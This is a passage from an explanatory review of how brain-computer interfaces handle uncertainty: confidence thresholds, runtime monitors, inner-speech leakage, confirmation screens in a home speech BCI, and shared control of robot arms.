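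The guarantee does not justify treating a set with one command as certain, because it is an average over all sets. Suppose there are two possible commands. Half the sets contain both, so they are always right, and the other half contain one and are right 80% of the time. Overall coverage is the promised 90%, but the device acts only on the one-command sets, which are wrong 20% of the time. Coverage is also averaged over commands, so it could be 99% for "grasp" and far lower for "stop". *ConformalHDC* includes a version that sets a separate cut-off for each command.

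A new user, or the same user on a bad day, may also break the exchangeability condition. *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal methods on clinical EEG, sorting brief events into six types. When the test patients were different from those used to set the cut-off, every method fell well short of its promised coverage. When the researchers mixed all patients together at random, the standard method still covered only 53% of events against a target of 80%, while a version that set the cut-off from the most similar held-out recordings reached 87%. Differences between patients can't explain the 53%, because random mixing should make the trials exchangeable and the theorem should then hold. For a BCI, the safest course is to keep checking coverage during use with trials whose correct answer is known.

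### Trading coverage for accuracy

Selective classification means answering only when uncertainty is below a cut-off. It is judged by coverage, the share of signals the decoder answers, and by accuracy on those answers. Kim, Ko and Lee applied it to EEG from healthy adults who spoke one of twelve words aloud, such as "water", "pain" or "help me", or rested. They measured uncertainty by entropy and set the cut-off on held-out trials to give the coverage they wanted. Their ensemble of 32 networks was right 70.9% of the time when it answered every trial, about 81% when it answered 70% of them, and 87.0% when it answered half. For 1,000 attempts, those figures work out as follows.

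| Coverage | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 709 | 291 | 0 |
| 70% | 567 | 133 | 300 |
| 50% | 435 | 65 | 500 |

Halving coverage removes 226 wrong answers and 274 correct ones. About 47% of the 300 least certain answers were correct, so withholding them, which leaves 70% coverage, is worthwhile if a wrong answer is more than 1.9 times as bad as no answer. About 66% of the next 200 were correct, so withholding those too is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than 2.9 times as bad. The ratio for the cup in the last section was 3.3, which would favour 50% coverage over 70%. If a wrong word on a screen is only twice as bad as no word, 70% is better.

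At 50% coverage, the decoder answered about 41% to 56% of the time, depending on the word. Kim, Ko and Lee call this balanced, and no word was dropped entirely. But a decoder that treats all words alike leaves "help me" unanswered about as often as "TV", and the researchers list their single global threshold as a limitation. Their participants could also speak normally, and people who can't may not produce the same signals. Speaking aloud moves the face and jaw, and some of that muscle activity may have remained after filtering and helped the decoder.

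How much accuracy a decoder can gain by rejecting trials depends on its starting accuracy. In the comparison by Suurmeijer and colleagues, the correlation method rose from under 60% accuracy to over 80% on one dataset, but only by rejecting 70% of trials. The single neural network gave the best combination of high accuracy and few rejections. It was overconfident, but its confidence percentages still ranked easy trials above hard ones. A designer can use such a decoder by choosing the cut-off based on its measured error rate instead of its stated confidence.

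### Checks that don't rely on confidence alone

*Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* describes GUARDIAN, a monitor that sits between an EEG decoder and a robot arm. It checks three properties of the signal up to 100 times a second. The monitor blends the decoder's probabilities with an even split across all four commands, and the blended probabilities must not be too spread out. Activity between 20 and 45 Hz, which often comes from muscles, must stay within 2.5 standard deviations of the user's normal level. The most probable command must not have changed too often over the last ten readings. If the signal passes, the monitor turns the command into a plan and checks that the object is within reach, the arm's position is safe and the planned step can follow the current one. The arm halts if any check fails.

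The researchers replayed recordings from nine healthy people through four decoders. The GUARDIAN monitor halted 52% of trials with the most accurate decoder and 71% with the least accurate. They report a "safety rate" of 94 to 97%, which is the share of trials on which the monitor correctly stopped a wrong command or allowed a right one, not the share of movements that are safe. A monitor that halted every trial would score 73% with the least accurate decoder, which was right 27% of the time.

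Other figures in the paper make 94 to 97% hard to believe. For the best decoder, the reported rates imply that about 92% of the movements GUARDIAN allowed were correct. Yet that decoder's accuracy was 40% when its confidence was around 45%, and only 51% when its confidence was around 93%. If accuracy rises so little with confidence, a check on the spread of probabilities can't find most of the errors, and the muscle check accounted for only about a tenth of interventions and the flip-flop check for about a twentieth.

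The published settings also conflict with the results for one decoder. GUARDIAN blended the decoder's output equally with an even split across the commands. Even if the decoder put 100% on a single command, the blended entropy would be 0.77 of its maximum, above the limit of 0.75. The monitor should therefore have halted every trial, but the paper reports that it halted 68%. The design is sensible, particularly the checks on muscle activity and on whether a plan is possible, but its performance needs a new test.

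### Prosthetic hands

Designers of prosthetic hands also have to decide whether to act on low-confidence signals. Many of these hands read electrical signals from forearm muscles, which are stronger than EEG but just as easy to misread when the wearer moves in an unfamiliar way. *Effects of Confidence-Based Rejection on Usability and Error* (Robertson, Englehart and Scheme, 2019) reports that in earlier work, rejecting low-confidence movements improved real-time control for both able-bodied people and amputees. But designers had chosen the confidence threshold by rule of thumb, without knowing how it affected the balance between errors and false rejections.

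Shinde, Shete and Mehendale (2026), in *Confidence-gated temporal voting for EMG-based prosthetic arm control*, measured the trade-off between errors and delay for a low-cost arm, using muscle recordings from 13 able-bodied adults making three gestures. They compared a gate, which rejected predictions with a confidence below 65%, and a vote, which issued the most common of the last five predictions, made 0.4 seconds apart. Without either safeguard, 19.8% of commands were wrong, and the median delay was 0.60 seconds. The gate alone cut errors to 8.6% with a delay of 1.14 seconds, and the vote alone cut them to 9.4% with a delay of 1.68 seconds. Together they cut errors to 5.0%, with a delay of 1.95 seconds and 18.4% of predictions rejected. If they had caught errors independently, the combined error rate would have been about 4.1%, so they partly duplicate each other.

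The gate could not stop errors made with high confidence, which made up 7.4% of all predictions. This was partly because Shinde and colleagues rejected predictions by the probability of the top gesture. The gap between the probabilities of the top two gestures was better at separating real gestures from rest and from unfamiliar movements, and it needs no extra computation. A delay of nearly two seconds is also too long for some hand movements, such as catching a cup, though it may be acceptable for picking one up.

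### Waiting as a way to hold back

P300 spellers can save time by adjusting how long they collect evidence. Conventional ones flash groups of letters a fixed number of times, which wastes time when signals are clear and may provide too little evidence when they aren't.

*Increasing BCI communication rates with dynamic stopping towards more practical use* (Mainsah, Collins and colleagues, 2015) tested a flexible alternative with ten people with ALS. The speller had 36 characters, each starting with a probability of 1 in 36. After every flash, Bayes' rule raised or lowered each character's probability according to whether it had been in the flashed group and how much the EEG resembled a P300. The speller selected a character once its probability reached 90%. Rising from 1 in 36 to 90% requires evidence that multiplies the odds by 315. A clear signal provides this within a few flashes, but a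 noisy one may never do so. If no character reached 90% after 126 flashes, or about half a minute, the speller chose the most probable one.

The average time to spell 36 characters fell from 21 minutes with a fixed number of flashes to 10.5 minutes. Accuracy fell from 79.4% to 75.4%, or about one and a half characters, which was not statistically significant. A small real loss is still possible, because the study had only ten participants and their accuracy varied widely. Starting from letter probabilities based on the previous letter did not significantly change speed or accuracy, though participants liked that version best.

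People with weaker signals generally waited longer, as intended. But three of the ten were still too inaccurate for practical communication. The forced choice at the end matters for them because a wrong letter takes at least two more selections to fix, one to delete it and one to try again, while a missing letter takes only one. If each selection takes the same time and the later ones succeed, the speller should, under Chow's rule, select nothing whenever its best guess is less than 50% likely to be right. Mainsah and colleagues did not include that option.

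### When the user wants nothing

Outside experiments, users spend long stretches in the no-control state. A self-paced BCI, which the user can operate without waiting for a cue, therefore has to check continuously whether there is any command to decode.

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a device holds back, because the device makes so many decisions. Suppose a detector checks for a command ten times a second and is wrong on 1% of checks while the user rests. If each error causes a separate activation, the detector produces six false activations a minute. To produce only one an hour, it could be wrong on only 1 in 36,000 checks. Engineers therefore count false activations per minute or per hour of idle time, and report them alongside the share of real commands that the device detects.

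Because commands are rare, any one detection is also less likely to be real. Suppose a user gives 20 commands in an hour and the device checks once a second, catching 95% of commands and misfiring on 1% of idle checks. It detects 19 real commands and about 36 false ones, so only 35% of its detections are real, even though it is right on about 99% of checks. A decoder trained in sessions where half the trials contain a command learns too high a prior probability of commands for daily life, so its confidence in its detections will be too high at home.

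The prosthetic arm's gate rejected 80.9% of the readings taken while participants rested. The system made 2.5 predictions a second, so the gate alone would still pass about 29 readings per minute of rest. Voting should remove those that are brief or contradictory, but it can't remove a run of similar errors. The gate also rejected 17.6% of real gestures, and raising the threshold to protect a resting user would reject even more of them.

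GUARDIAN's decoders had no option for rest, and every replayed trial came from someone imagining a movement on cue, so the test doesn't show how the monitor would treat an idle user. Kim, Ko and Lee did include rest as a thirteenth class. Examples of rest need to cover what people do when they aren't using the device, such as chewing or arguing, and not only sitting quietly before a cue.

Click decoders and speech detectors add timing rules. If T15 raises the share of the 70-millisecond window that must favour a click, he prevents accidental clicks but loses brief intended ones. A designer can also block a second click for a short period after the first, so that one burst of activity doesn't count twice. A speech decoder with an output for silence can wait to start a sentence until the probability of silence has stayed low for a set time, and end the sentence after a long enough pause. Requiring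 a longer pause makes the system less likely to cut off a user who stops to think, but it delays every sentence.

### Keeping private speech out of the decoder

Speech BCIs have a harder version of this problem because a user who isn't speaking may still be thinking in words. Kunz and colleagues looked for such thoughts in tasks that didn't ask for inner speech. In one, participant T12 saw three arrows, remembered them during a short pause, and then moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers could decode each direction better than chance during the pause, using activity from a part of motor cortex involved in speech. They could not do so when she had to remember a single arrow or a drawing made of three lines, though the hand movements were similar. She was probably repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. Decoding was better when they told her to memorise the arrows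 in words than when she memorised them as a picture. A second participant showed a weaker effect, and only after the pause had ended.

In the counting task, decoded numbers rose as participants counted shapes, but for that analysis the researchers used a language model that could output only the numbers from one to twenty. With the ordinary large vocabulary, some of the count still leaked into the output, but the decoder did not transcribe it. It produced an average of 0.45 number words per trial for T15 and 2.0 for another participant, T16, compared with 0 and 0.09 when they imagined ordinary sentences.

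The researchers also asked T15 and T16 to think about things like a favourite film quote, or to clear their minds. A decoder trained on inner speech averaged 22.3 words per trial for T15's verbal thoughts and 9.3 for T16's. Most of the output was gibberish, and the researchers withheld it because they couldn't tell whether it reflected what the participants had been thinking. When the participants tried to think of nothing, the decoder still produced 5.8 and 4.6 words. Invented words may embarrass a user as much as leaked ones, because listeners will take them for the user's own.

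An emphatic private thought might be easier to decode than a faint one. *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* (Cohen and Zhang, 2026) reports brain scans of eight people who silently repeated syllables. Their speech motor areas were more active when the inner voice felt louder. However, brain scans measure blood flow and can't show what an implanted decoder would output.

Kunz and colleagues tested a way to keep speech BCIs that decode attempted speech from also decoding imagined speech. Decoders trained only on attempted speech could decode imagined sentences better than chance in all three people they tested. The researchers added imagined sentences to the training data and labelled them as silence, so that the decoder learned to output nothing for them. This largely preserved accuracy on attempted speech and prevented most output during imagined speech. They ran the test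 on recordings, in which participants imagined sentences on instruction using a 50-word vocabulary. They have not yet shown that the method works live or on spontaneous thought.

One system that decodes inner speech used an unlocking phrase to identify intended messages. It suppressed all output unless participant T12 first imagined saying "chittychittybangbang", which people rarely think by accident. In 80 live trials, half with the phrase and half without, the system responded correctly in 79. The lock was far more accurate than the speech decoding, which got 43% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary.

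Daily life would be a stricter test of the lock. The language model was set up for the phrase to come before half of all sentences, as it did in the experiment, but at home most inner speech would be private. Forty trials without the phrase also can't rule out a false unlocking rate of several per cent, and a person may think hundreds of sentences in a day. Setting the expected frequency of the phrase lower would reduce false unlocking but make users repeat the phrase more often. Because the phrase marks only the start of a message, the system may also output any stray thought the user has before it locks again.

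### What silence costs

When a decoder ignores a command, the user has to try again. If it responds to half of all attempts, the user needs two on average. If it responds to 30%, as the correlation method did when it reached 80% accuracy, the user needs more than three on average, and about one command in six fails five times in a row. These figures assume that each attempt has the same independent chance of a response. In practice, a tired user's failed attempts tend to cluster, and repeating them adds to the fatigue.

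Over a 50-minute session in the recordings used to test GUARDIAN, the decoder's accuracy fell from 48.2% to 42.9%, and the monitor blocked a larger share of commands, up from 49.2% to 57.9%. The reported safety rate rose from 93.8% to 95.2%, so by that measure the system improved even though it let a smaller share of commands through.

Confidence thresholds also affect some users more than others. With the same decoder and thresholds, GUARDIAN blocked 48.3% of commands from the person whose signals it decoded best and 58.1% from the person whose signals it decoded worst. The doubts about the monitor's accuracy apply to these numbers too, but one would expect this pattern from any fixed confidence threshold. An audit would naturally report such gaps. Mainsah and colleagues found a similar pattern in waiting times, and in their study poor performance did not track the severity of the disease.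 The three people with the lowest accuracy scored 3, 21 and 30 on a 48-point scale of remaining function, while another participant, who scored 1, was among the more accurate. A clinician therefore can't tell from disability alone which patients a threshold will affect most.

Lowering the threshold for people with weak signals gives them more responses but also more mistakes. Better sensors or more decoder fitting could give them more responses without adding mistakes.

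Some of the harm comes from the user not knowing whether the device missed the attempt, detected it but couldn't identify it, or was locked. Suurmeijer and colleagues suggest that a decoder that acts rarely but correctly might make users feel more in control and help them learn, but they worked with recordings and did not test this. A small light that comes on when the device detects an attempt it can't identify would at least let the user know to try again, and would do little harm if it came on by mistake.

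## Asking through confirmations, choice lists and revealing movements

If a light signals a missed attempt, the user still has to make the whole attempt again. A question can save some of that work by showing what the decoder has inferred and letting the user accept, reject or correct it. The device can ask with a yes/no prompt, a list, a preview or a movement of the robot. These methods differ in how much the user has to do and in what happens if the user does nothing.

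### Prompts, lists and previews

A yes/no prompt such as "Grasp the cup?" needs only the simplest answer, and it works well when one option is much more likely than the others. But a "no" doesn't reveal what the user wants instead. If the decoder gives five objects on a table probabilities of 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, asking about them one at a time, most probable first, takes an average of 1.95 questions.

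A ranked list shows all five objects together, so one selection is enough. But the user has to read the list, and the device has to distinguish five answers instead of two. If the right option isn't on the list, the time spent reading it is wasted.

A preview shows what the device is about to do, and the device goes ahead unless the user cancels. Gaze-controlled buttons work this way. When the user looks at a button, the device begins selecting it, and the user can cancel by looking away before the selection is complete.

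Previews take little effort when the device's guess is usually right, because the user only has to act when it is wrong. In the hot tea example, a wrong grasp has a penalty of 40, and asking a yes/no question has an average penalty of 2.58 if the device reads 90% of answers correctly. A preview lowers the average to 2.08 if it takes half as much of the user's attention as a question and the device is equally good at reading whether the user has cancelled. But this assumes that the user is watching. If the user has dozed off, an unanswered question leaves the arm still, with a penalty of 4, while an unanswered preview ends in a grasp that is wrong one time in five, with an average penalty of 8.5. Previews therefore suit actions that are easy to undo, such as typing a word, while grasping hot tea should require an explicit "yes".

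### Why the answer needs its own channel

A user's answer to a confirmation question is open to the same errors as the command if both pass through the same decoder. Suppose the decoder picks the wrong object on 20% of attempts and misreads 10% of "no" answers. If the two errors are independent, the device grasps the wrong object on 2% of attempts despite asking. But if fatigue causes both, the device might misread 40% of "no" answers after a wrong first reading, which would raise the rate to 8%. Testing yes/no accuracy on a rested user would not reveal this.

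Card and colleagues found that the signals from the electrodes in T15's home speech system changed with his alertness. On a day they analysed in detail, decoding tended to be worse when the signals were weaker, which was also when he seemed tired. A spoken "yes" or "no" at those times would have been harder to decode, as would the sentence it was meant to check. The answer would also have been only one word long, and T15 reports that very short utterances are among the hardest for his decoder.

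T15 answers with his eyes instead. A camera below the screen tracks his gaze, so electrode faults and drift in the brain signals don't affect it. Gaze also works better than the cursor he controls through his implant, provided the buttons are large. Card and colleagues compared the two using a measure that combines speed and accuracy. On a grid of 36 large tiles, he achieved 2.59 bits per second with gaze and 1.67 with the neural cursor. On a grid of 196 small tiles, he achieved 0.80 with gaze and 2.90 with the neural cursor.

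The interface design follows from those numbers. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) describes large round buttons that pull a nearby gaze point towards their centres. T15 used gaze on the BCI's own screens and the neural cursor on his personal computer, where the buttons are small.

Gaze is also ambiguous because people look at things they don't want to select. Researchers call this the Midas touch problem (Chiossi, Imamaliyev and colleagues, *Anticipation Before Action*, 2026). Requiring a steady look, as T15's system does, reduces accidental selections but slows every deliberate one. Gaze tracking also needs suitable light and a clear line of sight, and ALS may eventually weaken the eye muscles. T15 could then answer with the neural cursor, but the cursor relies on the same electrodes as his speech decoder, so his answers would no longer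 be an independent check on the decoder.

### From attempted speech to a finished sentence

T15 is Casey Harrell, a climate advocate who joined the BrainGate2 clinical trial in 2023. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, written with Card, he describes a day that starts when his wife connects the equipment. After about five minutes of decoder fitting, he can talk, and he spends the day on messages, video meetings and family life.

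When Harrell starts trying to speak, the system detects the attempt and shows words on the screen as it decodes them. He ends the sentence by looking at a "Done" button or by staying silent for six seconds. The timeout works like a small preview, because the software treats the sentence as finished unless he carries on. Once the sentence ends, the software reprocesses the entire recording, and language models rescore the candidate sentences. With the newer of his two decoders, this takes a median of 1.8 seconds, or 5.2 seconds for sentences of 20 words or more.

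Harrell then sees a rating screen, where he can mark the sentence "correct", "one word wrong", "mostly correct" or "incorrect". He uses "correct" strictly, so "cat" for "cats" counts as an error. "Mostly correct" means at least two thirds of the words are right. Each of these ratings returns him to the start, and also shows anyone reading the screen how far to trust the words.

A fifth button opens the correction screen, which first offers a list of whole sentences. In an example from Peracha and colleagues, the decoder has produced "Hello how did you?" and the alternatives include "Hello how is you?" and "Hello where did you?" None is right, so the user selects "did", and a language model suggests replacements, including "are". He can also add or delete words, ask for new suggestions, or spell a word on an on-screen keyboard. He then rates the corrected sentence, and can send it to the synthetic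 voice or type it into his computer. He can also set playback and typing to happen automatically.

The system also uses sentences Harrell has confirmed as correct to refit the speech decoder in the background, so carelessly confirming a wrong sentence would train the decoder on a mistake. He estimates that he presses the wrong rating button on less than 1% of sentences, though the researchers can't check this because they don't know what he meant to say.

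### What corrections cost

At first, Harrell had to repeat the whole sentence if any word was wrong. Repeating a sentence risked new errors in words that were already right, and a sentence that has failed once is probably harder than average. Peracha and colleagues found this impractical, even though an eleven-word sentence takes him only about 12 seconds at his usual speed and just over half his sentences come out entirely correct. They worked with Harrell on three successive correction screens.

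| Correction screen | Average time spent | Sentences then marked fully correct | Time per fully correct sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of whole sentences | 19 s | 40% | 48 s |
| Sentence list and word lists on separate screens | 34 s | 41% | 83 s |
| Both lists on one screen, with more editing tools | 62 s | 59% | 105 s |

The last column is the time divided by the success rate. By that measure, each new screen took longer than the one before, and the second added almost no accuracy. Peracha and colleagues conclude that Harrell found the final version worthwhile and preferred accuracy to speed once he had decided to make a correction. That is plausible, since he was free to leave the screen at any time. A minute is a reasonable time to spend getting a sentence in a report right, but at his average speed he could say five more sentences in that minute.

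The screen may not account for all of the rise to 59%. According to the timeline in Card and colleagues, a more accurate speech decoder came into use on day 602 after the implant operation, two weeks before the final redesign. Better decoding changes which sentences need correcting and how many errors they contain. Harrell's own estimate is also lower than the rate in the logs. He thinks he gets a sentence completely right on 30 to 40% of his visits to the correction screen, although he can nearly always fix a word or two.

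Choosing from word lists accounted for 91.2% of successful corrections, and choosing a whole sentence for 8.8%. The whole-sentence list took 2.0 seconds per word, compared with 2.6 for word correction. The gap per sentence was larger, at 18 seconds against 46, because Harrell used the whole-sentence list for shorter sentences, which averaged 9 words rather than 18.

The whole-sentence list rarely contains the right answer because each doubtful word multiplies the number of possible sentences. If two words are doubtful and each has four plausible readings, there are 16 possible sentences, and a list of five must leave out at least 11. Two lists of four words, one for each doubtful word, cover all 16. By selecting a word, Harrell also gives the decoder the location of the mistake, which it lacks. Across 23,566 sentences that he corrected in full, he changed an average of only 1.33 words per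 sentence.

When the lists fail, the user can spell the word on an on-screen keyboard, which is slow but dependable. Harrell marked 76% of sentences fully correct when he had typed a replacement, compared with 65% when he used the other editing tools. The keyboard is the only one of these tools that can produce any word, including names and passwords that a language model is unlikely to suggest.

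### Accuracy in conversation

Nature Asia's *Brain implant restores communication independence at home* (2026) reports that Harrell's word accuracy was above 99% in cued tests. In home use, 92% of his sentences were at least mostly correct, at an average of 56 words per minute. The two percentages measure different things. The 92% consists of 53.3% that were correct at once, 12.9% that Harrell corrected himself, and 26.1% that remained mostly correct. It therefore includes sentences he fixed on the correction screen, and it counts a ten-word sentence with three wrong words as a success.

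Harrell used the system on 444 days, averaging about 412 sentences a day. At the average accuracy rates, roughly 108 of each day's sentences remained only mostly correct and 32 were incorrect. His use rose from 3.7 hours a day to 9.5 once his care partners could start the system without a researcher, so he evidently found it accurate enough to depend on.

Accuracy is lower at home than in the tests partly because he chooses to mouth the words silently there. This tires him less and is faster than using his voice, which reached only about 31 words per minute in the tests.

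In written answers to the researchers, Harrell says the decoder has more trouble with utterances of about three words or less, because it works better with more context. He also suspects that most of his completely incorrect sentences come from his "obsession about trying to get the exact right word". In the logs, longer utterances were less likely to be entirely correct, but one wrong word usually leaves a long sentence understandable and can make a short one lose its whole meaning.

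Listeners can't always notice the errors. Harrell rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct, but the sentence is fluent English, and a colleague hearing it from the synthetic voice would have no reason to doubt any word.

### When a question costs the user a turn

Fluent mistakes are a good reason to confirm a sentence before the voice speaks it. A wrong word in an email to an employer can do lasting harm, and the user may not be able to explain the mistake quickly enough to undo it. Confirmation also stops output the user never intended. When Harrell fell asleep with the speech decoder switched on, it sometimes detected speech and produced nonsense. Card and colleagues counted 3,714 such "sentences" while he was tired or asleep, about 2.6% of all sentences with eye-tracking data. At least five occurred on 37% of days.

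They identified these mainly by the absence of detected gaze for at least two minutes. The count is approximate, because someone can be awake but out of the camera's view. Still, a device could apply a similar rule in real time and keep the voice silent until the user had looked at the screen, without hindering an attentive user.

Other confirmations take time. If Harrell lets the six-second timeout end a typical sentence, about eight seconds pass between his last word and the final text. Using the "Done" button can cut that to around three, not counting any rating or correction. In ordinary conversation people reply within a fraction of a second, so even three seconds is long enough for someone else to start talking or change the subject, after which even a perfectly worded joke no longer works.

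Harrell writes that keeping up with a conversation was "out of the question" before he had the decoder, and that he can now take part. One of the three improvements he most wants is a decoder that turns brain activity into voice as he tries to speak, without first producing text. Such a device would leave almost no time to confirm anything, so he would have to correct himself afterwards, as other speakers do.

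Confirmations are also tiring, though the evidence is thin, and Card and colleagues did not systematically measure the participant's fatigue. Each rating takes about a second of steady looking, or about seven minutes a day at his rate of speech, which seems modest for someone who uses the device for nine or ten hours. Corrections require far more reading and selecting.

When a sentence has one mistake, Harrell usually tries to fix it, partly because the researchers told him how valuable correct sentences are. If a sentence is completely wrong, he marks it incorrect and moves on. He switches the rating screen off three or four times a week, when he is moving his chair out of the eye tracker's range or needs to talk very quickly in an emergency. He estimates that this accounts for less than 1% of his sentences.

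Those few sentences may matter more than their number suggests. An urgent request is likely to be short and to depend on one exact word, and his decoder handles such sentences worst. Turning off the rating saves time when a mistake could do the most harm, but keeping it on could be worse if it delays a call for help. It is better to send a few urgent messages without decoding their words. Harrell's interface has a horn button that attracts attention, and fixed phrases such as "I can't breathe" could have buttons too. When his chair is out of range of the eye tracker, these messages would need another trigger, such as a decoded hand gesture.

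For everything else, the check should depend on where the words are going. Text for a report or an email can wait on the screen until the user approves it. Speech to someone in the room should come out promptly unless the user has asked for a check, because the listener can ask for clarification.

### Movements that reveal the goal

A person steering a robot arm can answer a question without looking at a screen if the arm first moves to a place where different goals require different commands. Suppose a cup stands ahead and to the left of the hand and a glass ahead and to the right. If the arm can currently move only forwards and backwards, the user will push forwards for either object, so the command doesn't distinguish between them. If the arm switches to sideways movement, the user has to push left for the cup or right for the glass.

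Gopinath, Thompson and Argall, in *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*, choose such positions by calculating how much the next command would reveal. Their measure is the mutual information between the command and the goal:

I(s) = Σ_g b(g) Σ_u p(u | g, s) log₂ [p(u | g, s) / p(u | s)]

Here s is the robot's position together with its current control mode, meaning the direction in which the user can move it. b(g) is the present probability of goal g, and p(u | g, s) is the probability that the interface registers command u if the user wants g. The last term, p(u | s), is the probability of that command averaged over all goals. (The base of the logarithm only sets the unit, which is bits here.)

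In the forwards-only mode, the command is equally likely for both objects, so the fraction is 1, its logarithm is zero and the measure is 0 bits. In the sideways mode, with the cup and glass equally probable, a perfectly read command provides 1 bit, enough to identify the object. If the interface reads 90% of commands correctly, the command provides 0.53 bits, and at 60% only 0.03 bits. Moving the robot makes the user's command more informative, but it can't make up for an interface that barely detects what the user does. Gopinath and colleagues therefore measure each person's errors with the interface and include them in p(u | g, s).

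The robot and the user take turns. If the user's goal is still uncertain on the robot's turn, the robot moves to the nearby position or control mode with the highest score. The score is the amount of information about the user's goal, minus a penalty for distance from the likely goals. If the goal is fairly clear, the robot moves towards it. The user can't interrupt the robot's turn.

Nine people tested the method by steering a simulated object on a screen with a sip-and-puff device, which registers breaths in and out through a straw. The object could move in two directions and rotate, but the user could control only one of these at a time. In the comparison condition, the robot used its turns to move towards the most probable goal. With revealing moves, participants took fewer turns, switched control mode less often and finished sooner, and all three differences were statistically significant.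 They reached the goal on 93% of trials with revealing moves and 90% in the comparison condition.

Participants didn't report significantly less effort, however. The average workload score was 32.75 with revealing moves and 34.45 without. They felt that the robot worked out their goal faster when it made revealing moves, but helped them towards the goal better when it headed for its best guess. A revealing move may take the robot sideways or even backwards, which looks like a detour to the user even though it gives the software information.

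An earlier test with a real robot arm, reported in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020), had a similar problem. The arm changed only the control mode, and only when the user pressed a button to request it. The software simulated a movement in each direction and scored how clearly the probabilities of the user's possible goals would separate. The score was a rule of thumb that combined the highest probability, its lead over the second highest, the spread among all the goals and how fast the probabilities would diverge.

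Eight people used the arm to reach for objects, pour from a cup and put the cup down. With switches in a headrest, which can send very few commands, the method significantly reduced button presses. With a joystick, the presses needed to request help cancelled out the saving. Completion times did not differ significantly. Participants succeeded on 148 of 160 trials with the method and 94 of 96 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the method did not appear to improve success rates.

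Most participants preferred the new method, but only half found it user-friendly. Each request took 2 to 2.5 seconds to compute. Participants often asked for a revealing mode and then switched out of it before giving any command, so they waited for the question but never answered it. Gopinath and Argall suspect that people didn't understand how their commands would help the robot. A short label such as "push left for the cup, right for the glass" would make the question explicit.

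Neither study used brain signals. The method may suit EEG control, which also has few commands and frequent errors. However, a user who controls an arm by imagining movements would have to adapt each time the arm changed what those movements did.

### Asking only when the user seems unsure

A device could ask fewer questions if it could tell when the user needed one. Chiossi and colleagues propose using EEG for this in mixed-reality headsets, where people select objects by looking at them. If the user's brain activity indicates confidence, the selection would go ahead at once, and the user would have a short time to undo it. If it indicates moderate uncertainty, the system would ask for a light confirmation, such as a slightly longer look. High uncertainty would require an explicit confirmation, such as pressing a controller button. The aim is to avoid both the delay of confirming every selection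 and the mistakes that get through when none are confirmed.

The proposal relies on the stimulus-preceding negativity, a slow EEG shift that builds up while a person waits for an informative event. Chiossi and colleagues recorded it from 28 healthy young adults who looked at icons for three quarters of a second. In some trials participants were told to select the icon, which then did something, and in others only to observe it. Decoders trained on each person's own data distinguished the two instructions with an average accuracy of 78%. The best decoder tested on people outside its training data reached 69%.

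It is generous to assume that a device could recognise doubt as accurately as those decoders recognised the instruction. But if it could, and a user was unsure about 10 of every 100 selections, a device with 78% accuracy would ask for confirmation about 28 times instead of 100. About 20 of those questions would be unnecessary, and the device would miss about two of the ten doubtful selections. At 69%, it would ask about 35 times and miss about three. Asking fewer questions would be worth those misses for harmless selections, but not for riskier ones such as hot tea.

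It is still unclear whether EEG can detect doubt in this way. The participants followed instructions to select or observe, and nobody asked them how sure they felt. Chiossi and colleagues infer uncertainty from the signal, which they say was strongest when people observed an icon and expected no feedback. But the coefficients in their statistical model add up to −7.67 microvolts for that condition and −8.17 for selecting with feedback, so the stronger negative signal is in the condition where users should have been most certain. Instruction and feedback together explained only about 0.1% of the variation in the signal. The decoders used the whole pattern across the scalp, so they could still find a difference, but it may not be a difference in certainty. Chiossi and colleagues did all the decoding after the experiment and have not built the three-level confirmation.

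Even a perfect detector of the user's doubt would not show when the decoder's output is uncertain. In the headset, the eye tracker can usually tell fairly well which icon the user is looking at, so the main unknown is whether they want to select it. With a speech or movement BCI, the user may be sure they want the cup while the decoder has picked the glass. A system that asked only when the user seemed unsure would miss that error. It would also have to ask when the decoder was uncertain, so it would avoid fewer questions than the headset example suggests.

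## Acting on a guess in shared control of cursors, robot arms and wheelchairs

A device can also help without asking the user anything. Under shared control, the user starts steering, software infers where they are heading, and an automatic assistant helps move the device that way. The user keeps steering, so they can prevent a wrong guess from leading to a wrong action if they have enough control left. How much control they have depends on how the software combines their commands with the assistant's.

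### Inferring a goal from part of a movement

People usually take a fairly direct route to what they want, so a movement is evidence against any object that it would be a detour to reach. Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues (2015), in *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation*, turn this idea into a probability for each object. They add the cost of the movement so far to the lowest possible cost of finishing at the object, then subtract the lowest cost of going there directly from the start. The result is the cost of the detour, d, and

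P(movement | object) ∝ e^(−d)

Bayes' rule then combines this with the prior for each object.

Suppose a robot hand is at the near edge of a table, 50 cm from both a cup and a phone. The cup is 30 cm to the left and 40 cm ahead, and the phone is 30 cm to the right and 40 cm ahead. The two are equally probable at first, and every 10 cm of detour on the way to an object divides that object's likelihood by e (about 2.7). If the user moves the hand 20 cm straight ahead, the detour is the same for both objects and the odds stay even. If the user then moves it 10 cm to the right, the total route is 8.3 cm longer than the direct one for the phone and 24.7 cm longer for the cup. The difference of 16.4 cm makes the phone e^1.64, or 5.2, times as probable as the cup, which raises the phone's posterior probability to 84%.

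That figure depends on the software's assumption about how efficiently people move. If every 5 cm of detour carried a penalty of 1, the same movement would give the phone a probability of 96%. That would be overconfident for someone whose decoded movements wobble, so the designer has to fit the penalty to each user, much as temperature scaling fits a decoder's confidence to its accuracy.

In their live tests, Muelling and colleagues used straight-line distance as the cost and gave all objects the same prior. With that cost, the probabilities depend only on where the hand started and where it is now, so a swerve towards the cup and back has no lasting effect.

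### Blending the two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, treat assistance as a weighted average:

movement = (1 − α) × U + α × P

U is the user's command, P is the assistant's command towards the goal it predicts, and α is the assistant's weight, between 0 and 1. (Some papers, including Muelling and colleagues', use α for the user's weight instead.) The weight usually rises with the assistant's confidence, so the user steers alone at first and gets more help as the goal becomes clearer. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude from a user study that the weight should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

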